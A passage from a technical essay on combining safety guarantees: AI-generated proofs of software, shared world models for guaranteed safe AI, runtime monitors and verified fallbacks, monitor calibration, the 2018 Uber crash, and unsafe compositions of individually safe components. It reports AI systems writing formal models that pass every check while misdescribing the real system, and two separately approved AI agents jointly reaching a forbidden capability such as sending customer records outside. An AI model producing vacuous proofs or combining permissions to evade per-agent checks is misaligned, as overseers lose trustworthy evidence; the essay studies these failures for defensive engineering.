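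Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result is evidence of the proofs' value as well as their limits. Protocols of this kind are very hard to get right, and proof seems to have removed the errors in them. Testers can also use the result to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit aimed at the boundaries and the specifications, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

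More recent verified software has failed in similar places. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes a test that fed random inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib. The test exposed a buffer overflow (a read or write beyond the memory set aside for some data) in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on.

Companies can also announce more than they have proved. In October 2025 two companies announced that they had verified all the core "chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual processor that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Cody Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, found that the work had proved strong security properties for certain parts, and described its known limitations and further gaps discovered later. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*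 (2026) is part of a bitter dispute over five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Cryspen responded with a long post on the strengths and limits of its methods, and accused its critics of bad faith.

### Proofs for 123 libraries on one model of a machine

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem released by far the largest body of such proofs. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude turned these tests into theorems about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

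The theorems state that each of 239 test programs ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, confirmed the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

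Claude also found and repaired bugs during this work, hundreds of them according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change a library to complete the proof, the theorem covers only the repaired version.

The theorems concern compiled machine code, the form a processor executes. As Keles points out, this means users don't have to trust the compiler or a definition of what the programming language means. They still have to trust a model of the processor and a model of how Linux runs a program. Anthropic's model describes a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, running a single-threaded program that contains its own fixed copy of every library it needs. OpenNET lists multithreading, libraries loaded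 at run time and misbehaving hardware as risks outside the proofs.

Anthropic notes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual standard library on Linux, at run time. The proofs were for a different machine and used musl, a simpler standard library. A compiler turns the same source code into different instructions for each processor, so a theorem about one version doesn't automatically hold for another.

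The same C code can behave differently on different processors. On Linux, C's basic character type runs from 0 to 255 on RISC-V, but from −128 to 127 on x86. Suppose a library uses each character of its input as a position in a table with 256 entries. For the byte 200, the RISC-V version reads entry 200, but the x86 version interprets the byte as −56 and reads memory before the start of the table. A correct proof that the RISC-V version never makes a memory error would therefore not apply to the x86 version.

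Other researchers have begun to model x86 with glibc under Linux, which is more common than musl on RISC-V but much harder to reason about. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete run of a program on this system. The routine that compares two strings uses 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V, but 316 in the version that glibc selected for the researchers' processor. glibc also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl before a simple program begins its own work.

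This proof has its own assumptions: the processor must be the same as the one in the developers' virtual machine, Linux must not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The processor matters in practice because glibc selects different routines for different processors. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up and still covers only single-threaded programs with fixed copies of their libraries.

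An engineer therefore can't combine the two results to conclude that libexpat is free of crashes on an x86 server with glibc. One result shows that many libraries don't crash on modelled RISC-V machines, and the other shows that a particular program behaves well on a modelled x86 machine. Someone would have to prove again, in the x86 model, that libexpat doesn't crash, or prove that the differences between the two machines don't matter for this library.

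### What cheap proofs change

Proving a guarantee again for a different model used to be impractical. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years. Leip's team began in mid-September 2026 and published at the end of October. If proofs take weeks of computing instead of years of expert work, a company can produce a separate proof for each processor it supports and a new one after each update. Many mismatches between models exist only because proving the guarantee for the right model would have taken too much work.

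Proofs that take little effort are also good for finding bugs, even when the formal model is imperfect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code project asked Claude to formalise a software toolkit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. Each bug could be confirmed in the real code, so the formal model didn't have to be accurate in every other respect.

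A claim that no bugs remain requires an accurate model. If an AI system reads a program and writes the model itself, it may leave out an error path, and the proof will still succeed. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which several leading AI models wrote formal models of existing systems. These were almost always correct in syntax but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. When asked to model Etcd, a widely used data store, Claude wrote a model that passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. It essentially reproduced the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd implements.

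A formal theorem can also misstate the claim it is meant to express. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave an AI system the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. When the system formalized the statement, it made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement was true and easy to prove. The resulting guarantee is vacuous, like the merged contract for roads that are both dry and snowy.

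Engineers can catch this kind of error with little effort by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. They can also test a model by running it and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Anthropic's project included a verified interpreter for part of Python. OpenNET reports that this interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and that the remaining differences were known edge cases. Such tests can't prove that two programs are equivalent, but they can expose mismatches that a proof checker doesn't detect.

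No automatic check can determine whether a specification expresses what people want. Tolmach and Klaus list some of the choices that must be made before proving anything about a queue that several programs share: whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations happen in one indivisible step. Two AI agents that prove two properties of this queue could easily make different choices. Somebody has to compare these choices, and their number grows with the number of proofs.

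Keles adds that readers used to assume a verified program had a meaningful specification, because the work took years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. That assumption no longer holds when software can produce proofs in bulk. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved and the components they had to trust. Without those details, engineers can't compare the models behind the guarantees they want to combine.

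### One world model for all guarantees

The most direct way to avoid conflicts between models is to use only one, as Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for **guaranteed safe AI** would. Its world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification and the certificate, which is the verifier's proof that the system meets the specification, both refer to this model.

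The world model need not be a single prediction. It can be a set 𝒲 of possible descriptions, with probabilities for some uncertainties and only ranges for others. For an AI system π and a specification φ, a certificate could then establish that

Pr(φ holds | W, π) ≥ 1 − ε for every W in 𝒲

The guarantee applies whichever description in the set is correct. If none of them is correct, it doesn't apply.

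In the braking car example, a shared world model would define d once, say from the front bumper, and the perception team would have to add the 2 m between bumper and camera. The model would also contain a single coefficient of friction μ, so a team that assumes μ ≥ 0.6 and a team that assumes μ ≤ 0.4 could no longer overlook the conflict. A shared model of WPA2 would have contained both the handshake and the packet counter.

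Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is developing the tools for this. It began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director, and has a budget of £59 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes languages in which teams of people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and certificates that a computer can check efficiently. The original plan also had an area for machine learning, but the programme now consists of tooling and applications. Several theory projects have closed, including one on the core representation, but others continue, such as a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

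The current aim is to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control, and funding is open for work on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a modeller can match a model of a processor to its manual, which describes what each instruction does, while no such manual exists for a street.

Guarantees that rely on the same world model can fail together, like the two detectors that shared a clock. If the model leaves out black ice, every guarantee built on it fails on black ice. As with other shared assumptions, this matters more for two arguments meant to support the same claim than for a claim that needs both the perception and the braking guarantee. Simulated drives generated from the model can't reveal the omission, and ScenicProver's simulations have the same limitation. At least one of the arguments should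 use evidence from outside the model, such as drives on real winter roads.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, and ARIA's theory teams are working on models that deliberately allow more outcomes than could really happen. People can also inspect an explicit model, correct it and record the changes, which is hard with assumptions scattered over dozens of proofs. A model of one power station or warehouse can be far smaller than a model of the world. If observations during operation contradict the model, the system can switch to a simpler and safer mode.

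Breadth has a price, however. Suppose the car can see 50 m ahead and must stop within 45 m to keep its 5 m gap. Ignoring reaction time and errors in the distance estimate, its highest safe speed is √(2 · μ · 9.81 · 45) m/s for the lowest friction μ in the model:

| Lowest friction in the world model | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (dry asphalt) | 96 km/h |
| 0.2 (packed snow) | 48 km/h |
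| 0.05 (wet ice) | 24 km/h |

If the model must allow for wet ice at any moment, the guarantee holds only for a car that drives at 24 km/h, even in summer. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the friction, but then the guarantee depends on another sensor.

Making a model broader also can't supply a variable it lacks. The WPA2 handshake model allowed an attacker to block, repeat and forge messages at will, but it had no counter, so it couldn't represent an attack that resets one. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the critical reply to proposals of this kind, similarly argues that many of the dangers people most want to rule out, such as an engineered disease, involve physical processes too complex to model in enough detail, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

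The same reply expressed doubt that AI would make formal verification much easier in time to help. The proofs of October 2026 have made that objection outdated for software. It still partly applies to physical systems, because the hard part there is obtaining a correct model, and a faster prover doesn't supply one. If AI agents also write the world model, as ARIA plans, it could contain the errors that Tolmach and Klaus describe, and every certificate depends on that model.

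Engineers can also keep several models and prove how they relate. CompCert, a C compiler, has been proved to preserve what a program does when translating it to machine code, so a suitable guarantee about the C program also holds for the machine code. Similarly, the perception and controller teams could keep their separate models if each proved that its model includes every behaviour of a more detailed model that both teams share. Each team could then use a model simple enough for its own proof, and an error in one team's simplification would make the proof relating its model to the shared one fail. The shared model would still have to match the real car, and only measurements can provide evidence of that.

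## Monitoring assumptions in operation, and safety functions that interfere

Even with a good model of the car, engineers can't know in advance whether a given drive will meet their assumptions. For example, the braking car's perception contract stops applying when the car enters fog. Engineers can prepare for this with a **monitor**, a program that estimates during operation whether an assumption or safety property still holds, and a plan for what the car does if that assumption or property fails.

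### Switching to a verified fallback

In the **Simplex architecture**, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex, unverified controller runs the system most of the time. A decision module hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the system reaches a state from which the simpler controller couldn't keep it safe. Engineers have used this pattern in flight control and spacecraft. *GURU* (2026) applies it to a hierarchy of AI agents, where a rules engine chooses between an agent's proposal and the output of a validated program. A **shield** instead checks each command and changes only those that would lead to an unsafe state.

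With either design, the safety proof needs contracts for the monitor and the fallback, but not for the learned controller. Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary object, and the fallback brakes at 8 m/s². To keep the 5 m gap, the fallback must take over at least 30 m away, as in the earlier example. If the distance estimate can be 2 m too high, and the car travels another 2 m in the 0.1 s between the decision module's checks, the module must switch to the fallback once the estimate drops to 34 m. While the estimate is above 34 m, the proof requires only that the learned controller not exceed 20 m/s.

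The proof assumes that the monitor detects problems in time. If fog makes the estimates unreliable when the object is 50 m away, the fallback has to take over within one second, because the car covers 20 m in that time. Even an accurate monitor is too slow if it needs several seconds of images to recognise fog.

The fallback must also be able to recover from the state in which it takes over. On packed snow, the car can brake at only about 2 m/s² and needs about 100 m to stop, so taking over at 34 m is far too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a safe switching rule depends on how engineers characterise the states from which the fallback can recover. They can calculate cautious conditions for switching in advance or have the system calculate the recoverable states during operation, which takes computing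 time. Some designs use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation doesn't finish in time.

A monitor may also share an assumption with the component it monitors. If the decision module relies on the learned controller's camera, fog can mislead both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. Its design lets the learned and safety layers cooperate in perception. This can let the safety layer be less cautious than it would be alone, but the safety layer's proof then has to hold even when the learned layer's information is wrong.

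False alarms limit how cautious a monitor can be. With ten checks per second and one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the car would brake needlessly every 100 seconds on average. Control can also switch back and forth when the estimate fluctuates around the threshold. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, for instance by switching to the fallback at 34 m and back only above 45 m.

### Combining the outputs of several monitors

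A proof usually rests on several assumptions, and a monitor can often give only a probability that its assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a method for combining these probabilities in three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula over them that is sufficient for safety. For the car, this might be "visibility is at least 50 m, and friction is at least 0.6, and the clock is accurate".
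2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on recorded runs.
3. Combine the outputs with a function that suits the formula. The result estimates the probability that the safety guarantee applies at that moment.

A monitor is calibrated if its outputs match the frequencies. Among all the moments when it outputs 0.8, for instance, the assumption should hold 80% of the time. For a monitor M and an assumption A, the **expected calibration error** is the average difference between the two:

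ECE = E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ]

The **conservative calibration error** considers only overconfidence, and takes the worst case over all outputs p:

CCE = max over p of ( p − Pr(A | M = p) )

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The assumption holds in 80% of the cases where the monitor outputs 0.9 and in 70% of the cases where it outputs 0.5. The monitor's expected error is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. Its conservative error is 0.1, because only the output of 0.9 is too high. A monitor with a conservative error of zero or less never overstates the probability.

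If safety requires all the assumptions to hold, several functions are possible. Here they are for two sets of outputs from three monitors:

| Function | Outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Outputs 0.99, 0.99, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.729 | 0.098 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.693 |
| Lower bound without independence | 0.7 | 0.08 |

The lower bound is the union bound again, so for three outputs of 0.9 it is 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. The average is a misleading estimate of the probability that all three assumptions hold. It is 0.9 no matter how many monitors output 0.9, and it stays high in the last column even though one assumption has almost certainly failed.

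The product is correct if the assumptions are independent. When all of them must hold, a shared cause of failure makes the product too low, which is the safe direction, and a tendency to fail at different times makes it too high. Ruchkin and colleagues instead write that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of failure. A shared cause is dangerous when one assumption out of several is enough, as with argument legs.

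Even the lower bound of 0.7 holds only if each 0.9 is still correct once the other monitors' outputs are known. Ruchkin and colleagues similarly assume that the combined confidence adds no information about an assumption beyond what its own monitor provides. They prove limits on the product's calibration error for two assumptions and leave three or more to future work.

The system is safe whenever its assumptions hold, so if the combined output never overstates the probability that they hold, it never overstates the probability of safety either. But it may understate safety, because the system can also be safe when the assumptions fail. A car that usually keeps a safe distance from the car ahead in fog is safer than a visibility monitor would indicate. A small expected error therefore also requires that the system is rarely safe when its assumptions fail.

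### Tests on a car and an underwater vehicle

The researchers tested the method on two simulated vehicles with neural network controllers. The first was the mountain car, a hill-climbing car that Waite and colleagues also used. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise lay within the verified range. The other checked whether recent observations fitted the model, which assumed the less steep of two possible hills. The data came from 2,002 runs.

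The second was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's distance and heading were within the verified range, and the other checked its movements against the model. On average, in a third of the 194 runs, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

The table shows how well the outputs predicted safety. Discrimination is the probability that a random safe case gets a higher output than a random unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

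| Monitor | Car: expected error | Car: conservative error | Car: discrimination | Underwater: expected error | Underwater: conservative error | Underwater: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
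| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression had the lowest or joint lowest expected error on both vehicles, but it needs recordings of both monitors together, so separate teams can't calibrate their monitors independently.

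A conservative error of 0.18 means that in some range of outputs, the product overstated the chance of safety by 18 percentage points, which is large for a safety system. When the researchers recalibrated the monitors with a higher penalty for overconfidence, this error fell to −0.08 for the underwater vehicle but stayed at 0.176 for the mountain car. One of the car's monitors had become more cautious on average but less cautious in its outputs above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using this kind of confidence estimate as an early warning, not as the final judgment of safety.

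In newer work, Peper and colleagues calculate a confidence before deployment, defined as the probability that the true error rates in a new environment lie within the ranges their model allows. A company can use a low value to rule out deploying a car in an unsuitable city, but not to respond to fog during a drive. Zheng and colleagues want a component to report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that a Simplex layer can respond.

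### Monitors that change their own data

In the experiments by Ruchkin and colleagues, nothing acted on the monitors' outputs. In a Simplex system, a low output triggers the fallback, which may put the vehicle in situations that the recorded runs don't contain. This intervention can therefore invalidate the calibration.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for **conformal prediction**, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers record how far a pedestrian strays from the predicted path on each of nine drives, and the largest deviation is 0.8 m. If a tenth drive comes from the same source, each of the ten deviations is equally likely to be the largest, so the tenth is at most 0.8 m with probability at least 90%. In general, for n recorded drives and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the k-th smallest deviation, where k is (n + 1)(1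 − α) rounded up.

This method needs no model of how pedestrians behave, but it assumes that the drives are **exchangeable**, meaning every order of the ten results is equally likely. If the car uses the 0.8 m bound to keep further away from pedestrians, they may walk differently in response, and the tenth drive would then no longer resemble the first nine.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The pedestrian was supposed to stay within a calculated radius of the predicted path on 90% of runs. When the researchers calculated the radius only once, the pedestrian stayed within it on close to 0% of runs.

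Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, found that the error rate can be above or below its target. When three simulated vehicles all used such bounds, they were outside their predicted regions 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. When only one of two vehicles used the bounds, the figure was 0.3%, against a target of 15%. That vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and only 90.5% of runs succeeded.

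A safety filter can even make a safe system unsafe. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example with a quantity x that starts between 0 and 1 and must never become negative:

1. According to the engineers' model, x changes at the rate u, where u is the command. In reality it changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers x.
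2. During calibration, the command is always −0.3. This makes x rise, so every run is safe. The model's error stays below about 1.34 on 90% of runs.
3. The engineers add a filter that requires the predicted rate of change to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. This would keep x from becoming negative if the model's error were at most 1.34.
4. The filter therefore sends positive commands of at least 0.84. The model's error rises above 2.5, and x becomes negative within a second on practically every run.

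The margin of 1.34 was supposed to protect against errors in the model. It failed to protect against a wrong command direction, an error few engineers would make, because the calibration runs never included a positive command.

### What the repairs cost

One repair is to recalibrate after every change to the controller, repeating this until the bounds settle. Binny and Dixit did this in four rounds of 250 runs each. With three vehicles, the share of positions outside the predicted regions fell from 40.4% to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor each time. The guarantee applies only once the bounds have settled, and they may never settle. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the bounds started to change again when the researchers ran more rounds.

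The 2025 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adds a margin that also covers the effect of the next change. Suppose the car keeps a radius of 2 m around a pedestrian's predicted path, and new data show that 1 m would have been enough. Each 1 m change in the radius changes the pedestrian's deviation from that path by at most 0.25 m. The car can then reduce the radius to 1.2 m, because this 0.8 m change could increase the deviation by at most 0.2 m, from 1 m to 1.2 m.

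In the simulation, this method kept the pedestrian within the radius on at least 90% of runs throughout. The radius settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the invalid one-time calibration, so the car had to take a longer route. Each round used 1,000 runs, and the first radius had to be safe already. Each round's guarantee held with 95% confidence, so after 20 rounds the union bound gives no confidence that all the guarantees were valid.

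The method also needs a limit on how strongly others react, which is hard to justify for people. A pedestrian who waits for a car might cross if it were slightly slower, so a tiny change in speed could alter the pedestrian's path by several metres. In the 2026 paper, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate a similar limit for the model's error, but it grows exponentially with the length of the run and can become too cautious for long ones. Engineers can estimate this limit from data instead, which lowers the overall confidence.

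Feedback doesn't always cause failures. In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others, and no method led to a collision, even without the extra margin. The other drones had learned in training to avoid collisions, so changes in the first drone's behaviour affected them very little.

### Two braking systems in the same car

Safety functions can also interfere by acting on the same controls. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added an automated driving system to the car, a Volvo with factory-fitted emergency braking. The car switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

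The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports two reasons for this. The radars of both systems used the same frequencies, so each might have misread the other's signals. The brake module also was not designed to choose between commands if both systems sent one. In contract terms, the assumption for each radar was that no other radar on the car used its frequencies, and the assumption for the brake module was that automatic braking commands came from only one system.

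Switching one system off removed the conflict, but it left emergency braking to Uber's system, which relied on the human operator. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms, and it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits after the delay, it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually.

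The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time, so it failed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then waited for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 m. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

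Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going 43.8 mph at 1.5 seconds before impact, slightly above the 43 mph maximum Volvo designed its pedestrian function for. Even so, the result suggests that the disabled function would have helped considerably.

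Uber had a technical reason for disabling Volvo's braking and another for suppressing sudden braking, but together these decisions made safety depend on one person's attention. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that showed whether operators were watching the road.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system's emergency braking command takes priority. Both systems could then operate together. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph.

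### Fixed priority, arbitration and joint synthesis

In the earlier example, one function demands at least 6 m/s² of braking for an obstacle ahead, and the other allows at most 3 m/s² when a vehicle is close behind. With **fixed priority**, engineers rank the functions in advance, for instance so that the obstacle function always overrides the other. This is easy to verify, but the ranking may be wrong in some situations. If the obstacle is only a plastic bag and a lorry is close behind, the car brakes hard unnecessarily and the lorry may hit it.

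Turning a function off, as in the Uber car, is the crudest form of fixed priority. Once the radars no longer interfered, a rule to apply the harder braking command would also have been simple and would have kept Volvo's protection.

With **arbitration**, a separate module chooses between the commands according to the situation. Uber and Volvo adopted arbitration after the crash because which of their systems should take priority depends on the circumstances. An arbiter can take the lorry into account, but it needs accurate information about what is behind the car, and the accuracy of that information is a further assumption to prove or monitor.

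Switching between commands can also invalidate both functions' proofs. Suppose one function commands braking at 8 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s², and the arbiter alternates rapidly between them. The car then brakes at 5.5 m/s² on average, so from 20 m/s it needs 36 m to stop instead of 25 m. It may hit the obstacle even though the first function's command was correct at every moment. An arbiter should therefore let an emergency manoeuvre finish unless someone has proved that interrupting it is safe.

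In **joint synthesis**, engineers compute a single controller from all the requirements. The drone in the 2025 study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used a simple form of this. Its filter had one condition for each of the five other drones and, among the commands that met all five conditions, chose the one closest to the intended command. If five separate filters had run in sequence, a correction to avoid one drone might have steered it towards another.

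A joint controller can also avoid a conflict by acting earlier. If the car can see 50 m ahead and drives at 20 m/s, it can't both limit its braking to 3 m/s² and stop 5 m before an obstacle that comes into view. At 16 m/s it can, because it needs only about 43 m to stop. A controller designed for both goals would slow gently to that speed as soon as another car follows closely, before any obstacle appears. The separate functions wouldn't do this, because neither goal requires it on its own.

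Joint synthesis requires one model that covers all the functions, and engineers have to repeat the synthesis when any requirement changes. If a realisability check shows that no controller can meet all the requirements, they have to relax one. A car maker that buys its safety functions from several suppliers may not know enough about how the functions work to build such a model, and then has to use priority rules or an arbiter.

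## Safe components that form an unsafe system

Volvo and Uber each built a braking system to prevent collisions, but at first the two systems couldn't safely run in the same car. Whether safe components form a safe system depends partly on the kind of property engineers want to preserve when they combine them.

Most of the contracts for the braking car can be checked one run at a time. For example, the record of one drive is enough to tell whether the car kept its 5 m gap on that drive. Every drive includes a run of the controller, so any such property that holds on all of the controller's runs also holds inside the car, as long as the other components and the environment meet the controller's assumptions.

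### Properties that compare several runs

Security engineers often want a system's secrets to have no influence on its public outputs. An observer can't confirm this from a single run. If the secret and the public output were both 1, the observer can't tell whether a secret of 0 would have changed the output.

In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name **hyperproperty** for a requirement on a system's whole set of behaviours. An ordinary property is a set of allowed behaviours, and a system satisfies it if every behaviour of the system is in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of behaviours, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its behaviours is one of those allowed sets. The contracts defined earlier can't express such requirements because their assumptions and guarantees are sets of individual behaviours.

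Refinement can destroy a hyperproperty. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and publishes a random bit. Written as (secret, output), the possible runs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The output reveals nothing about the secret. A programmer then replaces the random bit with a copy of the secret, which leaves only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The original program allowed both runs, so the new program is a correct refinement, but its output now reveals the secret.

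Refinement preserves some hyperproperties, such as the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. The program with the random bit never met this requirement, but a program that does will still meet it after refinement removes runs, because every remaining pair of runs already met it.

Robustness, privacy and group fairness are also defined by comparing several runs, but they differ in how well they combine. Privacy losses add up predictably, whereas fair components can form an unfair system. Suppose a bank lends only to people who pass two checks, and each check passes half of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. If the same people pass both checks in one group, half of its creditworthy applicants get a loan. If everyone in the other group who passes one check fails the other, nobody in that group gets one. Each check satisfies equal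 opportunity, but the combination violates it by the largest margin possible at these pass rates.

### A secret that leaks only from the whole

In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that two components can each keep a secret and still reveal it when connected. In a simplified version of his example, component A receives s secret messages from outside and exchanges m secret messages with component B. When A gives a signal, both stop counting. A publishes whether s + m is odd or even, and B publishes whether m is odd or even.

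On its own, A reveals nothing about s. It can always send B one more secret message before the signal, so "odd" and "even" are both possible for every value of s. B protects the messages it receives in the same way.

When the two components are connected, with s = 3 and m = 4, A publishes "odd", because 3 + 4 = 7, and B publishes "even". The answers differ exactly when s is odd, so anyone who reads both learns whether s is odd. An extra message no longer hides this, because it changes both counts. Each component's proof assumed that the extra messages could be chosen freely without affecting any other public output. McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, that still holds when components that have it are connected.

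### Two harmless agents and a forbidden capability

Properties of single runs can also seem to fail when components are combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) presents a theorem about AI agents that share tools. It uses a **capability hypergraph**, in which each node is something a system can do and each rule lists capabilities that together make others available. The **closure** of a set of capabilities is that set plus everything it leads to. It is found by applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears.

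Spera illustrates this with 12 capabilities for booking a trip to Paris. Understanding the customer's request lets an agent search for flights and hotels and check visa rules. Finding the best price also requires the customer's profile, and booking requires the best price. Starting from the request and the profile, an agent can reach all 12 capabilities by applying such rules for five rounds. An agent that only understands requests can reach only the searches and the visa check, and an agent that only has the profile gains no new capabilities.

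An agent counts as safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. The theorem states that two safe agents can form an unsafe pair, and its proof needs only three capabilities and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together make f available, and f is forbidden.

For instance, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ emailing outsiders, and f sending customer records to outsiders. An agent with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two together can. If every rule had a single precondition, two agents could reach f together only if one of them could reach it alone.

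Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Researchers already knew of the same effect in logic programming and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine individually harmless permissions. The paper's contribution is to apply the mathematics to AI agents.

Two of its further results are wrong, although the theorem doesn't depend on them. One states that added capabilities bring diminishing returns, and Spera uses it to derive a guarantee for a simple method of choosing new ones. But in the three-capability example, u₁ alone adds one capability and so does u₂, while both together add three. The other states that checking whether a given combination is a minimal unsafe one is computationally hard (coNP-complete). The check takes only one closure calculation for the combination and one for each version with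 a single capability removed. Listing all such combinations can be hard, because there can be so many. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and each has three tools of its own that can supply it, there are about 3.5 billion.

### What each check assumed

The check on the agent with u₁ calculated what that agent can reach alone. It therefore assumed that no partner supplies u₂, but nobody wrote this down. As contracts, the two checks would read:

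- Agent 1, which has u₁: if no other agent supplies u₂, then f stays out of reach.
- Agent 2, which has u₂: if no other agent supplies u₁, then f stays out of reach.

Both contracts are correct, but each agent's presence alone makes the other's assumption false. Anyone who compares the contracts can see this before the agents run.

*Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) defines a contract for several agents so that each agent's assumption must follow from the guarantees of the others. The pair above would not meet this requirement because Agent 2 doesn't guarantee the absence of u₂.

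Spera distinguishes the theorem from assume-guarantee reasoning because neither agent breaks its guarantee. That is true, but assume-guarantee reasoning also requires checking the assumptions, and here they fail. The theorem is a good argument against approving agents one at a time and then letting them work together. It doesn't show that separate proofs about agents can never support a claim about the whole system, although the paper's title suggests it does.

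### How often tools depend on each other

Spera examined 900 trajectories (step-by-step records or plans of tasks that use several tools) and found that 42.6% contained at least one rule with several preconditions. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench G3, a collection of agents' calls to online services, and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG, a collection of tasks with labelled dependencies.

The choice of data favours a high rate. Both collections consist of tasks with several tools, and the "DAG" part of TaskBench leaves out single-tool tasks and simple chains. The paper doesn't explain how Spera selected about 500 of the 12,657 ToolBench trajectories. A program labelled the ToolBench dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of them, with substantial agreement. The paper also describes two other collections as part of the validation, but lists their results as pending.

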